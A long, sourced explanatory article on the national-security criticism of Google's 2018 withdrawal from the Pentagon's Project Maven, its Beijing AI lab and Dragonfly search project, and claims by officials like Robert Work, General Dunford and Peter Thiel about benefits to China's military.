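# National-security criticism of Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, and the US–China AI race

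## What Google did for Project Maven, why it left, and what it was doing in China

Project Maven is a US Department of Defense programme that applies machine learning to military intelligence, at first to drone video. Google began work on it in September 2017. On 1 June 2018, after months of protest by its employees, the company told staff that it would not renew the contract. Former and serving defence officials, members of Congress and the investor Peter Thiel later criticised Google on national-security grounds, objecting that it had turned away from its own country's armed forces while expanding in China, whose government wants civilian technology to serve its military. Americans still cite the episode in arguments about AI competition with China.

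### How Maven worked

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, created Project Maven on 26 April 2017 with a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017). Work wanted the department to adopt AI much faster, and gave the new team the narrow first job of automating part of the analysis of video from small and medium-altitude drones in the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). The software would detect objects, classify them and raise alerts.

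The military had far more video than its analysts could watch. Allen (2017), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described analysts who counted cars and people on a screen and typed the totals into a spreadsheet. A team working around the clock could get through only a fraction of what one drone's sensors recorded, and nobody looked at most of the footage. Outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a problem like this, where data was plentiful and no lives were at stake if the software sometimes failed.

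Work quantified the shortage at a conference in June 2018, saying that three teams of seven analysts working without a break got through about 15 percent of "the tape", according to Defense One's *Google’s Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018). If effort scales evenly, full coverage would take 140 analysts (21 ÷ 0.15). Work did not define the tape, though the ratio fits Allen's account of a single drone. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran Maven, hoped that software would let each analyst do two or three times as much, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. On the same assumption of even scaling, Work's 21 analysts would then have covered only 30 to 45 percent of the video.

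Maven used deep learning, in which a neural network (a large set of simple calculations with adjustable settings) learns from examples. People first label the objects in recorded video. Cukor's team began with 38 classes of object. By December 2017 its labellers had marked more than 150,000 images, and they aimed to reach a million by the end of January. They needed so many because the same truck looks different at different heights, angles and resolutions. Computers then adjust the network's settings until its labels match the human ones. The trained model marks what it classes as vehicles or people in new video, and an analyst decides whether each mark is right and what it means. Users report errors to the developers, who revise the model. Cukor said in 2017 that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon".

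Accounts of the first results conflict. Within weeks of the first deployment, Allen reported strong praise from military users and put the programme's cost at about $70 million. The journalist Katrina Manson later interviewed hundreds of people for a book on Maven and found less impressive results. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) recounts from her book that special operators in Somalia thought the first software useless and disconnected it. More than half of the early detections were wrong, although during one live raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. Manson's account is more likely to be right because she had far more testimony to draw on. Google was therefore helping with a tool that still needed a great deal of engineering.

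### The contract

Google won its part of the work in September 2017 and held it through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia. The news sites The Intercept and Gizmodo revealed the deal in March 2018, and The Intercept described the arrangement as an attempt to conceal Google's role. Executives told employees that the contract was worth only $9 million. The Intercept then obtained internal material showing that Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, more than three times Allen's figure for the whole programme. It also reported that executives saw Maven as a way to win other defence contracts.

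A Google spokesperson told the BBC, in a statement MyJoyOnline reprinted, that the company was working on one part of Maven, for "non-offensive purposes", with open-source object-recognition software that any Google Cloud customer could use. The models drew only on unclassified data and flagged images for human review. Academic critics replied that Google was also supplying engineering expertise. Both descriptions can be true, but the Pentagon stood to lose more if Google was supplying expertise. Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) pointed out that anyone can keep using open-source code after its maker leaves. Engineers who know how to adapt that code to blurred footage from a moving drone are harder to replace.

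### The employees' case

Employees sent an open letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, asking the company to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote. The New York Times reported on 4 April 2018 that more than 3,100 people had signed, and eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018) gives the same figure. In May, Gizmodo reported nearly 4,000 signatures and about a dozen resignations. Some later accounts give the larger number for April. Even the higher count was less than 5% of Google's more than 88,000 employees, but the signers included dozens of senior engineers.

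The signatories' central argument concerned responsibility. A model that marks a vehicle can contribute to a missile strike, even though it does not fire the missile. "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties," they wrote, and they named military surveillance and "potentially lethal outcomes" as things they would not help to produce. They also argued that Google holds the data of people all over the world, who trust it not to take part in one country's wars, and that it would lose both that trust and future recruits if it became an arms contractor.

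More than a thousand academics, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Terry Winograd, extended the case in *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, an open letter published by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). They objected to targeted killing itself, and especially to "signature strikes", in which the military attacks people for patterns in their behaviour rather than for anything it knows they have done. They argued that better image recognition could not fix this problem, because the error lies in inferring guilt from behaviour. They also expected human review to weaken, because commanders would be tempted to reduce or drop it once they found the algorithms reliable, and the Pentagon already planned to put image analysis on board armed drones. Finally, they feared that Google might one day combine its users' personal data with military surveillance.

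Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, assured staff that the technology would not launch weapons or fly drones, and the company said that it would save lives and spare people tedious work. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, said in an interview with Harshaw (2018), *Relax, Google, the Robot Army Isn’t Here Yet*, that drones spend most of their time watching and that Maven was meant to help people make sense of what they record. But his examples of watching were following people and mapping terrorist networks, which is how a military finds people to strike. Allen, an admirer of Maven, acknowledged that drone surveillance can help to determine whether a person is a lawful target. Cukor had said publicly that people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". The employees therefore had good reason to treat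 Maven as part of the targeting process. Their prediction that human control would disappear was more speculative, and their belief that a company should have no part in such work was a moral judgement that many of their critics did not share.

Those who resigned also complained about procedure. Google had promised an update on its ethics policy within weeks of the news breaking, but they had not seen one by mid-May. One of them told Gizmodo that the company should have settled the ethical questions before it entered the contract.

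### The terms of the exit

Greene announced the decision at a meeting of the cloud division on Friday 1 June. Google would work on Maven until the 18-month contract ran out in March 2019 and would not seek another. Six days later Pichai published a set of AI principles. In them Google listed seven objectives, such as social benefit and accountability to people, and four kinds of application that it would not pursue:

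- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

In the same document, Google said it would continue to work with governments and armed forces on cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would actively look for more ways to help them.

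It is doubtful that these rules would have excluded Maven. Its declared purpose was to help analysts, and a lawyer could argue that injury was neither its principal purpose nor its direct result. Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, thought it unclear whether the principles would keep Google out of similar programmes. Harshaw, a Bloomberg writer, criticised the same vagueness from the other side, mocking the idea that training soldiers has nothing to do with injuring people. Google left Maven by choosing not to renew a contract, and the principles left room for it to choose differently on the next one.

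Project Maven continued to use Google's technology after the company's contract ended in March 2019. That month The Intercept obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff that an unnamed technology company would take over the work. The new contractor would use "off-the-shelf Google Cloud Platform" for some of it, which meant basic rented computing rather than Google's AI services. Walker said that the contractor had passed Google's internal ethics review and that Google was still exploring other military work. Kraus writes that Google's models had supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended, and that Maven's staff kept using them while another firm maintained them. This arrangement ended in early 2020, when Apple bought the firm and stopped its Maven work.

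### The Beijing laboratory

Google announced an AI laboratory in Beijing on 13 December 2017, three months after it won the Maven contract and three months before the public learned of the contract. Fei-Fei Li, chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, the division that held the contract, presented the plan at a developers' event in Shanghai (Li, 2017, *Opening the Google AI China Center*). Li had proposed the centre, and Pichai and Greene approved it, according to the technology publication Synced (2017). Both executives also defended Maven to their staff.

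Li said the centre's researchers would do basic research, publish it, sponsor conferences and work with Chinese academics, because China had many of the world's best people in the field. "The science of AI has no borders," she wrote. China Daily's *Google to open AI center in Beijing* reported a small group of researchers supported by hundreds of Chinese engineers. Data Center Dynamics' *Google launches AI research center in China* noted that Google did not disclose what it was spending. According to a later update to Li's post, Google disbanded the centre after two years and does no AI research in China. Google was also developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for the Chinese market, which became public only in August 2018.

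Basic AI research is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. *Google China 2.0 and the Ethics of AI Engagement* (2018), an analysis published by the think tank MacroPolo a month after the announcement, raised concerns about Chinese state surveillance. Google could refuse to sell products to the security services, but it could not stop ideas from spreading. An improvement in neural networks that helps a program play Go can also help a camera pick out faces in a crowd, and researchers take what they know to their next employer. The same reasoning weakens the case against a laboratory in Beijing in particular, because AI researchers publish much of their best work openly and a paper from California reaches Chinese readers just as fast.

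American critics saw military significance in the laboratory because of China's policy of military-civil fusion, also translated as "civil-military fusion". CSET's translators define it in *The 13th Five-Year Special Plan for S&T Military-Civil Fusion Development*, a Chinese government plan for 2016 to 2020, as a "two-way flow of technology and other resources" in which the military and the civilian sector strengthen each other. China's national AI strategy of July 2017, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), applies the policy to AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, called for regular coordination among universities, companies and the defence industry, and for AI that would support military command, decision-making and equipment. Google announced the laboratory five months later, so its executives could have read the strategy beforehand.

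*Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described the policy as still mainly an aspiration. Large state-owned firms dominated defence work, few private companies took part, and the government relied more on incentives than on force. The report accepted, however, that the party-state needs no law to make a company hand over technology. A January 2026 article in War on the Rocks still found a divide between military and civilian actors. The policy therefore gave the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the Communist Party's armed forces, a possible route to civilian research, but it did not guarantee that any given laboratory's work would reach the PLA.

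### Three charges

In his June 2018 remarks, Work combined three accusations that each need separate evidence, and later critics often did the same.

Critics accuse Google of a double standard for refusing Pentagon work on ethical grounds while seeking business or doing research in China. The charge could be fair even if the PLA never gained anything. Its strength depends on how similar the two activities were, since publishing basic research differs from working for a military under contract. It also depends on whether the critic means Google's executives or its employees. The executives had wanted both Maven and the Beijing centre, and the employees made them give up Maven.

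The transfer charge is the factual claim that Google's work in China gave the PLA technology or skill. To establish it, a critic has to trace a tool, method or trained person from Google's Chinese operations to a military user, and show that the PLA could not have got the same thing from Google's published papers.

The lost-capability charge is that Google's exit left the American military with worse AI, or with AI later than it would otherwise have had. Whether that is true depends on how much Maven relied on Google's engineers and how soon other companies could do their work. Google's office in Beijing is irrelevant to this charge.

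## 2018: the first critics, Dragonfly and General Dunford's remarks

### The Huawei letter

On 20 June 2018, less than three weeks after Google told its staff it would leave Maven, five members of Congress wrote to Pichai about the company's "strategic partnership" with Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications equipment maker (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2018). The signatories were Senators Tom Cotton and Marco Rubio and Representatives Mike Conaway, Liz Cheney and Dutch Ruppersberger, the only Democrat.

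Most of the letter concerned Huawei. The members cited a 2012 House intelligence committee report on the risks of Chinese telecommunications firms, and a February 2018 hearing at which the heads of six US intelligence agencies warned Americans not to use Huawei's products. The members raised Maven near the end. They asked Pichai to explain why Google would work with Huawei but not with the US military, and wrote that the company seemed "more willing to support the Chinese Communist Party than the U.S. military".

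This double-standard charge depended on treating business with Huawei as support for the Party. The members cited Huawei's "extensive ties" with the Party but did not describe what Google and Huawei were doing together, so a reader could not judge how much that work supported the Party. They described a danger to American networks and consumers, and did not accuse Google of giving anything to the PLA.

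The members' account of Maven also helped the employees' case. Google had called its work "non-offensive", but the members praised the project for improving "the accuracy of U.S. military targeting", partly to reduce civilian casualties. Cotton and Rubio wrote to Pichai about Huawei again in August 2019, joined by Senator Josh Hawley, after reports that Google and Huawei had worked together on a smart speaker. They objected that such speakers can double as listening devices (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senators Hawley, Cotton, and Rubio Demand Answers on Google’s Relationship with Huawei*, 2019).

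### Robert Work's speech

Work spoke on 26 June at a Defense One technology conference in Washington. He had signed the memo that created Maven, and after leaving office in July 2017 he had become an adviser to Govini, a big-data company. He therefore had a reputational interest, and possibly a business one, in closer ties between the Pentagon and the technology industry. Each of his arguments should still be judged on its own merits.

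Work said in Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* that the Pentagon had asked Google for what it "considered to be the absolutely least objectionable thing", teaching AI to look for things on video. (The article also explains his figure of 15 percent: the 21 analysts were watching the output of a single sensor system, Gorgon Stare.) Scharre agreed with him, telling VOA News (2018) that Maven was "clearly not a weapons technology" and did not cross the line at all. But the employees objected to what the military would do with the results, and Work conceded, "I fully agree that it might end up with us taking a shot." If Maven was the least objectionable job the Pentagon could think of, a company that accepted it could also expect more objectionable requests later.

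Work weighed the lives that Maven might help to take against the lives it might save, perhaps 500 Americans, 500 allies or 500 innocent civilians. The number was hypothetical, and neither account of the speech gives a calculation behind it. He thought better analysis could reveal terrorists before they attacked and keep American forces from striking the wrong people. Both benefits are plausible, but they depend on reliable software, and Maven's early software often didn't work.

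Two speakers on a panel later that day doubted that lives saved could be used as a measure. Heather Roff, a researcher at Cambridge University, said that it "starts to obfuscate second, third, and fourth-order effects" of a technology. She was thinking of multinational companies, but reports of her point differ. According to Defense One, she said that helping the US defence industry might also help other countries. VOA News reported what appears to be the same remark but gave it nearly the opposite meaning, that such help could damage the companies' business abroad. The VOA version makes more sense as a reply to Work, and it resembles the employees' worry about losing the trust of users outside the United States. Christina Monaco, of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, asked how many lives are saved by not acting. Her question is difficult for both sides because nobody can observe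 the deaths that a different decision by Google would have caused or prevented.

Work went on to say that the employees had "created an enormous moral hazard to themselves". Economists use "moral hazard" to mean people taking more risks because somebody else will bear the cost, as when a driver with full insurance parks carelessly. That cannot be quite what Work meant, because he said the hazard fell on the employees. He seems to have meant that people who withhold a tool that would have prevented deaths share the blame for those deaths. With the economists' meaning, he could have made a different and arguably better argument, that engineers in California could easily refuse the project because soldiers and civilians in war zones would live with the results.

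The disagreement rests on an old ethical question, whether failing to prevent a harm is as bad as helping to cause it. The signatories had written about harm they would help to cause, which many people consider worse. Even someone who considers the two equally bad would need to show that Google's refusal led to deaths.

Work was also "alarmed" by the precedent of Google's exit and hoped it was not "a canary in the coal mine". Two days later, General James Holmes, the head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, raised the same concern, saying he feared that such a public withdrawal would keep other companies away. He was gentler than Work about the protest, calling dissent "part of being an American", according to Axios' *What we're reading*.

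There was already some evidence against this. Captain Sean Heritage, who helped run DIUx, a Pentagon office that seeks out commercial technology, told the conference that the press was writing about a small number of people and that many in the industry were willing to work with the military. He thought attitudes had improved since the period just after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance. Google was still looking for military customers, and its representatives had handed out sales sheets at a special-operations conference in Tampa that May.

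Ethics was a minor reason for companies to avoid the Pentagon. Breaking Defense reported that the main barrier was bureaucracy, because most firms thought the department too small and unprofitable a customer to justify complying with its rules. Eric Gillespie, Govini's founder, said that only two of the world's top 100 AI companies did business with it, and that investors regarded the words "government customers" in a business plan as "the kiss of death". His 100 presumably included foreign companies that the Pentagon would never have hired, but if the count is roughly right, nearly all of the 100 were avoiding it for reasons unrelated to Google's employees.

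Work's most serious accusation was that the Chinese military would use "anything that's going on in that center" in Beijing. He inferred this from China's policy of military-civil fusion. Neither account of the speech records him naming a researcher, method or product that had gone from the laboratory to the PLA, and Google had announced the laboratory only six months before. The policy is good evidence that the PLA would want useful research from the laboratory and could try to get it, but not that it would use everything done there. Breaking Defense was more cautious in its own summary, writing that Google helped the Chinese military "indirectly and inadvertently".

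He added that he did not hear the same employees complaining about the Beijing laboratory. He was directing the charge of a double standard at the protesters rather than at Google's management, and events tested that charge within six weeks.

### Opinion writers, JEDI and Jeff Bezos

Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York and founder of the company that owns Bloomberg News, had attacked the decision in an opinion article almost three weeks before Work did. He called the decision a defeat for the country's security, for patriotism and for efforts to spare civilians in war. The Star reprinted the article as *Google's decision to ditch Project Maven is a grave error* (2018), but the phrase "grave error" does not appear in the text that Newsday published under his name.

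He argued that the software was largely meant to help the military avoid hitting civilians by accident, and that Google owed something to the Pentagon, whose research agency DARPA had helped to create the internet. He wrote that people who feared machines would one day make life-or-death decisions alone should stay on the project, because they could then influence what the military did next. Josh Marcuse, the executive director of the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body, argued similarly at the June conference, saying that the department needed industry's help to use a dangerous technology prudently. Allen made the case to scientists in the journal *Nature*.

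This argument comes closest of the critics' arguments to addressing the employees' own concerns, because it accepts that military AI could go badly wrong. But engineers have little influence over a customer if their employer will never refuse the work. Google's staff had just got the company to adopt a set of AI principles by refusing to continue.

Other writers went further than Bloomberg. Kessler (2018) predicted in the Wall Street Journal article *Google’s Anti-Pentagon Decision Will Kill More People* that the exit would make war and civilian deaths more likely. The Heritage Foundation's *Google Searching for Moral High Ground in the Wrong Places* called the employees gifted but "profoundly ignorant", and expected future wars to be more likely and more costly.

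These forecasts assumed that Google was hard to replace, but some critics gave reasons to doubt this. Bloomberg named Microsoft and IBM among the companies that Google had reportedly beaten to the first contract, and expressed hope that they would bid for the next one. The American Spectator's *In Abandoning Project Maven, Google Put Self Over Country* said the exit would hinder Maven in the short run, but acknowledged that many other strong companies worked with the military and that someone would develop the technology anyway. Trajectory Magazine's *Google to Separate from Project Maven* said the exit was unlikely to delay autonomous weapons at all. Nobody could have known in the summer of 2018 how Maven would fare without Google, because Google worked on it until March 2019.

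In October Google also withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion to modernise the Pentagon's computing with a single cloud system. The company said it "couldn't be assured" that the work would fit its AI principles, according to GZERO Media. It also said it would have bid for parts of the contract if the Pentagon had not insisted on a single supplier. This implied that Google would still sell the military some cloud services, but critics could now cite its withdrawal from JEDI as well as from Maven.

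Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, responded to this mood in San Francisco that month, saying that if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department, "this country is going to be in trouble". He was defending work that his own company was trying to sell. Amazon was the favourite to win JEDI, and Google's withdrawal from the bidding had removed a rival.

Forbes' *Google And Our National Security*, a commentary published two weeks after the JEDI decision, quoted Bezos with approval and criticised Google over JEDI, Maven and the Beijing laboratory together. It claimed that research at the laboratory would "directly help" Chinese military and intelligence agencies. Breaking Defense had used the word "indirectly" when it summarised Work's claim in June. The commentary offered no new evidence for the stronger claim, and it wrongly described Maven as a facial-recognition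 programme. Its account of the Pentagon's part in the problem was sounder, citing slow procurement and companies' fear of losing the rights to what they developed with government money.

### Dragonfly

By then the critics had a much better example of Google's conduct in China. On 1 August 2018 The Intercept revealed Dragonfly, the censored search engine that Google was building for China. Work had begun in the spring of 2017 and sped up after Pichai met a senior Chinese official that December, the month Google announced the Beijing laboratory. Engineers had built an Android app that would block websites and searches about human rights, democracy, religion and peaceful protest, and would return no results for some words and phrases. Google had shown the app to the Chinese government and could have launched the final version within six to nine months if officials approved. The writers' organisation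 PEN America wrote to Pichai with concerns about two other plans, a filtered news app and a cloud storage service that Google would run in China through a joint venture.

Six senators, three from each party, wrote to Pichai on 3 August. Google had stopped censoring its Chinese search results in 2010, after a cyberattack that compromised the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and the senators asked what had changed since. They also asked which blacklist Google was using and whether it would give users' search histories to the authorities. They wrote that the plan risked making Google "complicit in human rights abuses". *Warner, Colleagues Raise Concerns about Google's Reported Plan* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2018) does not mention Maven or the PLA, although Cotton and Rubio had signed the Huawei letter six weeks earlier.

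Pichai answered on 31 August without confirming that the project existed. He wrote that Google was "thoughtfully considering a variety of options" for China and that it was "unclear" whether search would be one of them, according to Bloomberg News' *Google failed to answer key questions on China* (2018). Warner told The Intercept that he was "really disappointed" and that the reply had "failed to provide any information" about the plan. In October Pichai called China "a wonderful, innovative market" and said that its size obliged Google to take a long view.

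Dragonfly ended without a clear announcement. In March 2019, Google insiders reported about 900 changes to its code between December and February, when work had supposedly stopped. Google called this "wholly inaccurate speculation" (TechSpot, 2019). On 16 July 2019, in answer to Hawley at a Senate subcommittee hearing, Google vice president Karan Bhatia said, "We have terminated Project Dragonfly." According to BuzzFeed News' *A Google VP Told The US Senate The Company Has “Terminated*, no one at the company had used that word in public before, and Bhatia did not rule out other products for China.

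Dragonfly strengthened the double-standard charge because Google could not defend it as open science that anyone could read, as it had defended the laboratory. Google was adapting a commercial product to a foreign government's political demands, and had shown it to that government before the public knew of it. Two months after Google promised not to build AI that contravened human rights, the public learned that it was preparing to hide search results about human rights. Executives who could accept China's conditions for search were badly placed to object to the Pentagon's video analysis on ethical grounds.

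The charge does not apply to the employees. Work had complained that he did not hear them object to Google's activities in China, but they did object to Dragonfly once they learned about it. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley later cited a letter that 1,400 of them had signed. Not all of them had necessarily signed the Maven letter, but employees who opposed both projects were applying the same standard to both governments.

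Dragonfly was very weak evidence for the transfer charge, because software that hides search results does not help an army find targets. Chinese companies already censored their own services, as the senators noted of the social network Weibo, so Google would have been following Chinese practice more than adding to it. The people most at risk were Chinese users, whose searches the police might have demanded to see. Someone could still suspect that a joint venture would have passed on engineering skills with military value, but that suspicion would need separate evidence, and Google never launched the service.

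### General Dunford at Halifax and in Washington

The most senior critic of 2018 was General Joseph Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces. On 17 November, someone asked him about Google and Maven at the Halifax International Security Forum in Canada. According to Defense News' *Saving America’s military edge will take money — and new ideas, Dunford says*, he began "Without highlighting any specific company" and said he had "a hard time" with companies that worked hard to enter the Chinese market but did not want to work with the US military. He said that sharing intellectual property with the Chinese was "synonymous" with sharing it with their military.

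Accounts differ slightly on whether he singled out Google. Associated Press' *US military chief says tech giants should work with Pentagon* agrees with Defense News that he avoided naming the company. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon Frustrated By Silicon Valley Rejection* also reports that he "pointedly" left the name out, but adds that he pointed to Google's search engine for China. It includes no quotation to support this, and the sentence reads like background added by the reporter. Most likely, Dunford described Google's situation closely enough for everyone to recognise it without naming the company. The Pentagon's own report of the event, *Great Power Strategy Affects DOD Priorities, Allocations, Dunford Says* (Garamone, 2018), omits the exchange.

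Dunford was more direct on 6 December, when David Ignatius of the Washington Post interviewed him in Washington. Ignatius described the Maven protest and asked what the general would say to employees at Google, Microsoft or Amazon. "Hey, we're the good guys," Dunford replied. He found it "inexplicable" that American companies would make compromises to do business in China, where the state restricts freedom and takes companies' intellectual property. The Sociable's *‘Man-machine teaming’ is a ‘critical element’ in AI competition with China* (2018) quotes him more fully, as saying that China then leaves those companies in "the dust bin of history". He doubted that "the people at Google" would enjoy a world order built on Russian or Chinese norms.

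Dunford made a different argument about intellectual property on each occasion. At Halifax he presented the PLA as the beneficiary, which extended the accusation of technology transfer to every company that shares technology in China. In Washington he mainly warned companies that they would lose their own intellectual property and their business with it, which can happen even to a firm whose technology has no military use.

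Dunford's appeal to "the good guys" compared the United States with its rivals, and he admitted the country sometimes made mistakes. An employee could accept the comparison and still object to signature strikes. At Halifax he had said he was not asking anyone to do something "unethical, illegal or immoral", but that was the point in dispute.

In the interview, Dunford also said he was confident that the United States could still defend itself, meet its commitments to allies and keep an overall advantage over any adversary. *Dunford Discusses Near-Peer Competition, Keeping U.S. Military Edge* (Garamone, 2018) reports his warning that if the country did not change course, whoever held his post "five or seven years from now" (late 2023 to late 2025) would have less confidence. At Halifax, he had given nearly the same warning for 2023 and 2024, and tied it to steady defence funding and to competition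 in space, in cyberspace and at sea.

The captions to the broadcast, C-SPAN's *Joint Chiefs of Staff Chair Dunford Talks to Washington Post* (2018), show that Dunford made the forecast while answering a question about AI, before Ignatius had mentioned Google, so Google's exit was not its basis. A few minutes later he connected the two subjects, saying that American forces had relied for decades on the ideas of private industry and that without access to them "we are not going to be competitive". He had also said that whoever led in AI "could very well have an overall competitive advantage". One company's departure from one programme would matter on that scale only if others followed, which is what Work feared when he spoke of a canary. The forecast is hard to check because it is about how confident a future general will feel.

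TechRadar's *Google urged to work with US military* reported Google's position that it had invested in China for years, would continue to do so, and was also working with the US government on healthcare and cybersecurity. This answered the suggestion that Google would do nothing for its own government, but not the complaint that it was choosing which parts of the Pentagon's work to accept. Dunford later said that this selectiveness had been his original point. In *America’s Place in the New World Order*, an interview with a student journal, Dunford (2020) said that he had never meant to "go to war with Google", and that cooperation with the US government was in such companies' long-term interest. He still thought it "just not possible", given military-civil fusion and China's treatment of intellectual property, that companies' work in China contributed nothing to the PLA's power. Like Work,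 he was reasoning from Chinese policy, and he gave no example involving Google.

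## 2019: the Senate testimony, Peter Thiel's accusation and the evidence

### The hearing of 14 March

Dunford took his complaint to Congress four months after Halifax, when he and Patrick Shanahan, the acting defence secretary, testified about the military budget on 14 March 2019. In his written testimony, Shanahan had complained about companies that voiced "ethical qualms" about the Pentagon, or even ended their work for it, while continuing to work with China. Senator Josh Hawley asked whom he meant. "I think we're talking about Google," Shanahan replied, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's official transcript, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Budget Posture* (2019).

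Hawley twice described Google as refusing to work with the Pentagon, and Shanahan corrected him both times. Shanahan first said that Google had not refused but had declined to continue "on certain contracts". When Hawley used the word again, Shanahan said that he had not heard "refuse" but saw "a lack of willingness to support DOD programs". His account was fair, since Google was still offering the military help with cybersecurity and recruitment. It also somewhat weakens the double-standard charge, because a company that turns down some Pentagon work is less inconsistent than one that turns down all of it.

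Shanahan agreed that Google's business in China benefited America's Chinese competitors. When Hawley pressed him for more, he said that state-owned enterprises made up $5 trillion of the Chinese economy, that civilian technology reached the military through "a direct pipeline", and that theft of American technology sped up the process. He did not connect Google to any state-owned enterprise or theft.

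Hawley then noticed Dunford nodding and invited him to speak. Hawley had asked about the Chinese government, but the general said that Google's work in China was "indirectly benefiting the Chinese military". A few sentences later, he said that "indirect" might not fully describe the situation, and added, "It's more of a direct benefit to the Chinese military." The benefit is indirect if a Chinese engineer reads a Google paper and years later builds something for the PLA, whereas a direct benefit suggests that the PLA gets something from Google's own operation. Dunford gave no fact to explain the change, and neither he nor Shanahan gave an example of anything that had passed from Google to the PLA.

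Hawley ended with the phrase "directly or indirectly", but his office's press release, *In Exchange with Hawley, Chair of Joint Chiefs Declares Google Providing* (2019), has the stronger "Direct Benefit" in its headline. The release attributes the claim to both witnesses, although Shanahan had used "direct" only for the pipeline inside China. Its excerpt starts after his first correction of "refused". Two days after the hearing, Trump accused Google on Twitter of "helping China and their military, but not the U.S.", Military Times (2019) reported.

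### Pichai's meetings with Dunford and Trump

IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military* reports that Google's spokespeople replied to Trump that the company was not working with the Chinese military and was working with the US government, including the Pentagon. Dunford had instead alleged that the PLA gained from Google's work whether or not Google cooperated with it.

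On 21 March, Dunford said at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, that a company doing business in China must typically accept a Communist Party cell among its staff, and that the cell would lead to the company's intellectual property "finding its way to the Chinese military". He called separating the Party, the government and the military "a distinction without a difference" (Defense One's *‘This is Not About Me and Google,’ Says Dunford* (2019)).

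This was more specific than the general appeal to military-civil fusion, and a Party cell could plausibly report on a company's unpublished code or plans. But Dunford was describing companies in general, and he did not say that Google had such a cell in Beijing or that one had passed anything on. The PLA also would not need an informant to obtain research that Google meant to publish.

Dunford insisted that the matter was "not about me and Google" and that he wanted companies to think about the wider effects of doing business in China. He also raised a concern unrelated to the PLA. About 6 percent of Chinese people belonged to the Party, he said, and AI would help them control the other 94 percent, as the treatment of the Uighurs already showed. To make this argument, a critic needs to show only that Google's work could help the police.

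Pichai met Dunford in Washington on 27 March and also saw Trump, in a meeting that did not appear on the president's daily schedule. *Trump Tweets About His Off-the-Book Meeting With Google's CEO* (Newcomb, 2019) quotes Trump as saying that Pichai was "obviously doing quite well" and had "stated strongly" that he was totally committed to the American military and not the Chinese one. Eleven days earlier, Trump had accused Google of helping the PLA. Pichai's assurance may have been sincere, but it gave the public no information about the laboratory.

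In a letter the next day, Hawley told Pichai to "meet with the American people" as well, by explaining in public what Google did in China and how the Chinese military might benefit. The letter, in the Office of Senator Hawley's *Following Google CEO Meeting with President Trump, Senator Hawley Calls on Google* (2019), repeats Dunford's point about Party cells and adds no evidence. The request was still reasonable, since Google knew better than anyone what its researchers in Beijing had worked on and where they went afterwards.

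### Thiel's speech and Mnuchin's response

The harshest accusation of the year came from Peter Thiel, a PayPal co-founder and Trump supporter who had invested early in DeepMind, the AI company that Google later bought. On 14 July he opened the National Conservatism conference in Washington by attacking Google for trying to take its search engine back to China while letting its Pentagon contract lapse, according to Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel Urges U.S. Probe of Google's ‘Seemingly Treasonous’ Acts*.

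Thiel made his accusation in three questions, which the technology writer Gruber (2019) quoted. He asked how many foreign intelligence agencies had infiltrated Google's "Manhattan Project for AI", whether Google's senior managers thought that Chinese intelligence had thoroughly infiltrated the company, and whether that was why they had made the "seemingly treasonous decision to work with the Chinese military", reasoning that China would steal the technology anyway. The last question assumes that Google had decided to work with the Chinese military, which Thiel needed to prove. He wanted the FBI and the CIA to investigate, but offered no evidence of infiltration.

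At a Senate hearing on 16 July, Google vice president Karan Bhatia announced the end of Dragonfly and denied that China had infiltrated the company (Washington Examiner's *Google exec denies accusations company has been infiltrated by China*). He told Hawley that Google did "very little" in China compared with other major technology companies, as The Edge Singapore reported. Google still had more than 300 employees there a year later, according to The China Project's *Google parent company Alphabet is back in China (because it never left)* (2020). They were a tiny part of its workforce, but enough to do useful research.

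Trump changed his tone again on the day of the hearing, calling Thiel "a great and brilliant guy" and promising that his administration would "take a look", according to Hong Kong Free Press (2019). On 24 July the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that he and the president "did diligence on this issue" and knew of no work by Google with the Chinese government that raised concerns (Hendel (2019), in *US Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin seemingly defuses Donald Trump’s ‘treason’ probe threat*). He said Google's work in China was "very minimal" and concerned only "open source" technology, according to Government Executive's *When Trump Threatens Google, Here’s What He Doesn’t Get* (2019). Two days later Trump tweeted that there "may or may not" be national-security concerns, which The Hill's *Trump hints at investigating Google’s China work over ‘national security concerns’* (2019) interpreted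 as contradicting Mnuchin.

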